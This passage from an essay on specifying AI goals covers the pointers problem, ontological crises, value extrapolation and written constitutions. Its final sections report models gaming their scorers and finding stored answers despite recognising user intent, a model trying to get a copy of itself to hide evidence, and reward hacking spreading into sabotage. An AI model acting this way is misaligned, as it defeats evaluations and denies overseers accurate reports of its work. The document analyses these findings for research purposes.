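| Hire a good comedian | 70 | 65 |
| Arrange dinner with old friends | 60 | 80 |
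| Pay everybody to smile and laugh | 100 | 15 |

The program pays everybody because its goal refers to the middle column. If its goal referred to the last column instead, the same knowledge would lead it to arrange the dinner. If the programmers protest, the program gains information about what they wanted, but the numbers in the middle column stay the same. The protest can't expose an error in the program's reasoning because there isn't one, just as Brian Cantwell Smith's factoring program made no arithmetical mistake when it returned 1 and 14.

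*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of Loosemore's paper, drew a comment that works like a renaming test for goals. The commenter wrote B001 for benevolence as the code defines it and B002 for what people mean by the word. A machine built to maximise B001 might work out that its programmers would have preferred B002, but the commenter asked why it would then switch. Loosemore replied that he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and that the commenter was repeating the standard story without addressing his argument. Another commenter accused him of shifting between the two senses.

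The renamed version seems to remove the contradiction. "This plan gives the most B001" and "the programmers wanted B002" can both be true, and a machine can believe both without thinking itself infallible. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, another comment on Loosemore's argument, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view as being that the machine would listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs, but that the protests might not change what it did.

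Loosemore's argument does work against a different kind of failure, in which the machine's goal refers to happiness but the machine wrongly predicts that people would be happy on the drip. Their protests are evidence against that prediction, and a machine that ignored them would be reasoning badly. Intelligence should correct false beliefs about how to reach a goal, but whether it also corrects the goal depends on what the goal refers to.

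Human behavior provides some evidence here, since Loosemore thought that intelligent machines should work more like people. A salesperson may know that a commission is meant to reward useful sales and still sell a customer something useless to earn it. But people also often do what others meant even when the rules would allow them to do less, so the human case shows only that someone can understand an intention without acting on it.

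### Asking before acting

Loosemore also argued that programmers could add checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they want and stop any plan that didn't match. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and thought it an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check its plans before acting would rewire anyone's brain without checking that plan first. He thought Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed that efficiency outranks every other instruction, when designers could rank it lower.

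Loosemore is right about this example. Satisfaction is a quantity that a machine can raise by changing the programmers, but rewiring them without approval would violate the condition "Do nothing until they approve."

Designers still have to specify what counts as approval. Suppose the machine summarizes a plan of 10,000 steps in two pages, and the programmers approve the summary. If the machine chooses summaries by how likely they are to be approved, it will tend to leave out whatever would have worried the programmers. Designers could require honest summaries, but they would then have to specify honesty. That may well be easier than specifying happiness, and a system that asks before acting gives people more chances to notice a bad specification.

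Bensinger considered a more general remedy, telling the machine to follow the real meaning of its instructions, but doubted that this would be easier than specifying human values directly. There may be no single procedure for working out what sentences mean, and understanding a request often requires knowing what the speaker wants. Programmers would also have to build this instruction into the machine before it could understand what the instruction means.

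### Pointing a goal at a concept

In the table, the obvious fix is to make the goal refer to the last column. A learned model has no column headed "people happy", so someone has to find what in the model corresponds to happiness and explain what "corresponds" means. John Wentworth named this problem in his post *The Pointers Problem*.

Wentworth starts from latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers because it can't observe them directly. People infer happiness from faces, for example, and can mistake a grimace for a smile. Most of what people value is latent. They want others to be happy, not just look happy, including strangers they will never hear about.

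Let M be a person's model of the world, Z the latent variables in it, and u(Z) the value the person places on them. A machine that wants to help has two options, and Wentworth finds a difficulty with each:

- It can maximise the person's own estimate, E_M[u(Z)]. It then inherits every error in M, and it can raise the estimate by making things look better than they are.
- It can use a more accurate model of its own. It then needs a translation from its variables to Z, and parts of Z may have no counterpart. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, for instance.

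Suppose a woman's father lives in a care home, and she judges how he is from a weekly video call. If he is content on two days out of seven and the calls fall on random days, he will seem content in about 29% of them. An assistant that maximises her estimate can raise this to 100% by scheduling every call on a good day, without making him content any more often. An assistant that uses its own model might predict his sleep, his heart rate and what he says to the nurses, but it would still need to know which of these predicted outcomes count as his being content.

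Asking the person for more guidance helps less than one might expect. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower if pictures of mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the machine may learn that people prefer killings to go unreported. If people rank the machine's actions instead, they have to foresee the consequences, and they may lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern person would have lacked them for genetic engineering.

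Watching people's behaviour also leaves gaps in what a machine can learn about their values. If nothing a person does affects a certain stranger, that person's choices contain no information about how much they value the stranger's happiness. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the general problem underdetermination, because many different sets of values fit the limited behaviour a machine can observe.

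A follow-up post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, adds that an optimiser with even a perfect model of a person's judgement would choose options that look good to that person but may not be good. It also claims that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. That claim goes further than the mathematics in the previous section, where omitting a luxury did fairly little harm but omitting a necessity was disastrous.

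Wentworth thinks the problem can sometimes be solved. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could work out what "tree" refers to. This is close to David Lewis's idea that words refer most easily to natural classes. It is much less clear whether happiness is as natural a class as trees.

Finding the concept in a system doesn't make the system act on it. A con artist may understand what makes people happy as well as a good psychologist does, without trying to make them happy. Designers need a system that has the concept, a way to identify it, and a way to make the system's choices depend on it. A superintelligent system would have the concept, which may be why Loosemore and Bensinger could agree about how much the machine would know and still disagree about what it would do.

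### When the terms of a goal disappear

Even a correctly specified goal can stop referring to anything when the system learns something new. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. The goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the goal then refers to nothing in the model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis because an ontology is the collection of things and states that a model contains.

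His worked example is a robot in a corridor. The robot believes that the corridor has four places. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. To carry the goal over, de Blanc looked for the best translation between the two models:

1. Give each new place a probability of matching each old place, and make a second translation from old places to new ones.
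2. Test the translations by prediction. Translate a new place into the old model, make a move there, and translate the result back. It should agree with what the new model predicts for that move.
3. Run the same test in the other direction, and test what the robot would see as well.
4. Adjust both translations until the total disagreement is as small as possible.

The best of ten runs gave this result:

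| New place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old place | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |

The value of a new place is the average value of the old places it matches. Only old place 4 had any value, so most people would agree that the robot should now stand at place 5, the new right end.

The answer would be less obvious if the robot's goal had been to stand at the old place 3. The same translation gives a value of 1 to the new place 4 and about 0.5 to the new place 3. In the short corridor, place 3 was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the longer one these are different places, and the method gives the higher value to the one next to the end. The original goal contains no information about which of them the programmer cared about, because they were the same place in the old model.

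The translation doesn't depend on the places' names, so it would pass the renaming test. But it doesn't work from structure alone. De Blanc assumed that the robot keeps the same sensors and movements, which serve the same purpose as a few grounded symbols in a knowledge base. He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the machine perceives, since its inputs stay the same when its theories change. But the machine may then manipulate its inputs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) tries to prevent this by defining goals over the machine's learned model of its environment. Specifications written by the designers would initially pick out the relevant objects in that model. This removes the incentive to fake the inputs, but a specification that picks out human beings is again a list of features, which a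 mannequin might satisfy.

People go through similar changes and usually keep their goals. Those who enjoyed sunrises still enjoyed them after learning that the Earth turns. De Blanc suggested studying how people manage this, particularly if the aim is for machines to pursue human values.

### Videos of happy people

In *Value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding*, Stuart Armstrong proposes a way for an AI to act on an ambiguous goal. In his example, an AI has been trained on videos of happy people. Its designers want it to make people happy (R₁), but the training data fit equally well with the goal of producing more videos of happy people (R₂). Ideally the AI would settle on R₁, but Armstrong suggests it may be enough for the AI to include R₁ among its candidate goals and apply a suitable diminishing return to each. The AI might then fill the universe with videos, but it would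 also act to make people happy.

Much depends on what "suitable" means. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources and assigns equal probability to the two candidates. It can use each unit to make one person happy or produce 1,000 videos.

| How each candidate's reward grows | Units spent on people | Units spent on videos |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number produced | 0 | 100 |
| As the square root of the number | 0.1 | 99.9 |
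| As the logarithm of the number | 50 | 50 |

With square roots, people still get almost nothing, because videos take so few resources to make. With logarithms, the resources needed to make each item don't affect the split, because multiplying a quantity by 1,000 only adds a constant to its logarithm. Each candidate therefore gets a share of the resources equal to its probability.

A commenter objected that a realistic AI would have exponentially many candidates, so the probability of the right one would be exponentially small. Someone replied that there would also be exponentially many versions of "make people happy". The objection was then narrowed to the claim that this helps only if the extra details are irrelevant.

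To put the narrower form in numbers, suppose the videos leave ten yes-or-no details of the goal open and every combination is equally likely. If all ten matter, only one combination in 1,024 is right, and with logarithmic returns it gets about 0.1 of the 100 units. If only three matter, one combination in eight is good enough, and these combinations together get 12.5 units. A thousandth of a galaxy's resources could still make a great many people happy. But diminishing returns guarantee the other candidates a share too, and pursuing some of them might undo that good by harming people, for example by forcing them to pose.

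Another commenter worried about Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. Logarithms weaken this effect but don't remove it unless the rewards have an upper limit.

The most constructive suggestion in the comments was to build in a bias, so that the AI treats a smile as evidence of a good state of mind and values that hidden state instead of the smile. Without this bias, the AI has little reason to prefer R₁, since the video files alone are enough to explain everything it saw. Armstrong said this resembled his own vague idea of defining the ways a machine can satisfy its reward signal without achieving the intended purpose, and telling the machine to avoid them. Both proposals require someone to tell the AI what kind of thing to value.

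Another comment described the proposal as less a solution to symbol grounding than an argument that the problem matters less than people think. That seems fair, except that the AI must still be able to form the concept of a happy person, or R₁ will never be among its candidates.

### Goals written in ordinary language

Developers now write many of their goals in English. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The first version, from 2023, contained instructions meant to prevent harmful or unhelpful answers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude struggled to apply them to new situations. This difficulty is an example of open texture. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026) describes the January 2026 version as a move away from a simple list. The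 new version relies more on general principles but keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

In its Model Spec, a similar document, OpenAI tells its models to prioritize the "letter and spirit" of higher-authority instructions when instructions conflict. The document also covers instructions that leave out details, which the model has to fill in while limiting side effects. An instruction to follow the spirit of a rule would be useless in the HAPPY program because the program contains only the rule as written.

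Unlike renaming HAPPY, which made no difference to its program, renaming a word in a constitution would affect how a language model interprets the document. If somebody replaced "honest" throughout with G0034, the model would have to infer the meaning of G0034 from the surrounding sentences. It could no longer draw on what it has learned from many examples of people using "honest", including in situations that the constitution's writers never considered.

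A short text can therefore be enough for a reader who already has the relevant concepts, because it only has to pick them out. For a program without concepts, the designer would have to list everything they want. Similarly, a short bilingual text could make it possible to read Armstrong's encyclopaedia in Linear A. The drawback is that the designer now depends on the reader's concepts, which they didn't write and can't inspect directly.

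Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. The model then acquires whatever habits training rewarded, so the constitution doesn't control it the way code controls a program. Those habits may differ from what the document describes if the rankings were wrong or if other parts of training rewarded something else.

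Language models fit neither side's picture very well. Bensinger assumed that programmers write the goal before the system understands anything, but developers first train a language model on text, which gives it a good deal of understanding before they start shaping its goals. Loosemore blamed the disaster stories on a rigid, logical design with an explicit goal statement. He recommended what he called swarm relaxation, in which very many small elements adjust to one another under weak constraints and no single line contains the goal. He said this had more in common with neural networks than with logic-based AI. Language models are neural networks, so their behavior is some evidence about whether his remedy works.

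### Principles that carried over

Several experiments suggest that models can pick up the intended meaning from limited training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training GPT-3 to follow instructions using examples that were nearly all in English. The model also learned to follow instructions in other languages and to answer questions about computer code, though it sometimes replied in English to a request in another language. "Follow English instructions" would have fitted the training data about as well as "follow instructions", but the model mostly learned the broader rule.

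In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a constitution with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Another model used it to judge answers during training. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in gaining power, although the principle doesn't mention power. Longer lists of principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. The experiment measured what the models said in conversation, which is weaker evidence of how they would act if breaking the principle earned a higher score.

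### Models that said users would object

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes models that raised their scores on programming and AI research tasks by tampering with the scoring or finding the stored answers instead of solving the problem. After one such attempt by o3, the OpenAI model it studied most closely, METR asked the model ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

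METR detected the behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, including every run on one of them. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

METR then added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to exploit the scorer in most runs. When the task's description said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 planned to exploit the scorer in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. METR also thought the model could probably tell that the situation was contrived.

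These results fit Bensinger's fourth step better than Loosemore's second. Earlier examples of this behaviour came from programs that could not understand what their designers wanted, so better understanding might have fixed it. In the ten-out-of-ten case, the model could identify the user's intention but still produced the other plan. METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including exploiting a flawed scorer.

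The answers to one question are limited evidence. On some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its actions were in line with what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain part of the behaviour. A model may also treat a test as a puzzle in which unusual solutions are fair. And an answer given afterwards shows that the model can recognise the mismatch when asked, but not that the mismatch played a part in its choice of plan. METR has some evidence on this last point, because the written reasoning it could examine discussed the exploits in much the same way as the model's output did.

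People given the same tasks could earn money for a high score, but METR knew of only one case of comparable cheating among them. It added that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

What a model learns from exploiting a scorer seems to depend on how its instructions describe the exploit. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that learned to exploit its training tasks and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. When the training instructions presented the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The associations a model has learned for words can therefore spread bad behaviour, as well as good, beyond the original task. The wording had much more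 effect during training than METR's warnings had on a model that was already trained.

### How much the score depends on counting cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

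| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Still, counting every run that passed the scorer as a success would have given the model a time horizon about 24 times as long as counting only the runs in which it did the task. The rate of cheating may also depend on how the tasks and prompts are worded.

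METR reported that the model also concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Misunderstanding doesn't explain concealment very well, since a system that mistook its behaviour for what people wanted would have little reason to hide it.

METR warned in a 2025 post that penalising cheating when it is detected could teach models to cheat in ways that monitors miss, and recommended repairing the scorer instead. This treats the behaviour as a specification failure and doesn't reward concealment, but like any patching, it depends on somebody finding each flaw.

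METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect and report. It said it might become more concerned if later models showed much less of it, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Fewer detected cheats could also mean that the models had come to pursue what their users intended. METR thinks that testing a model just before release can't distinguish between these explanations, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
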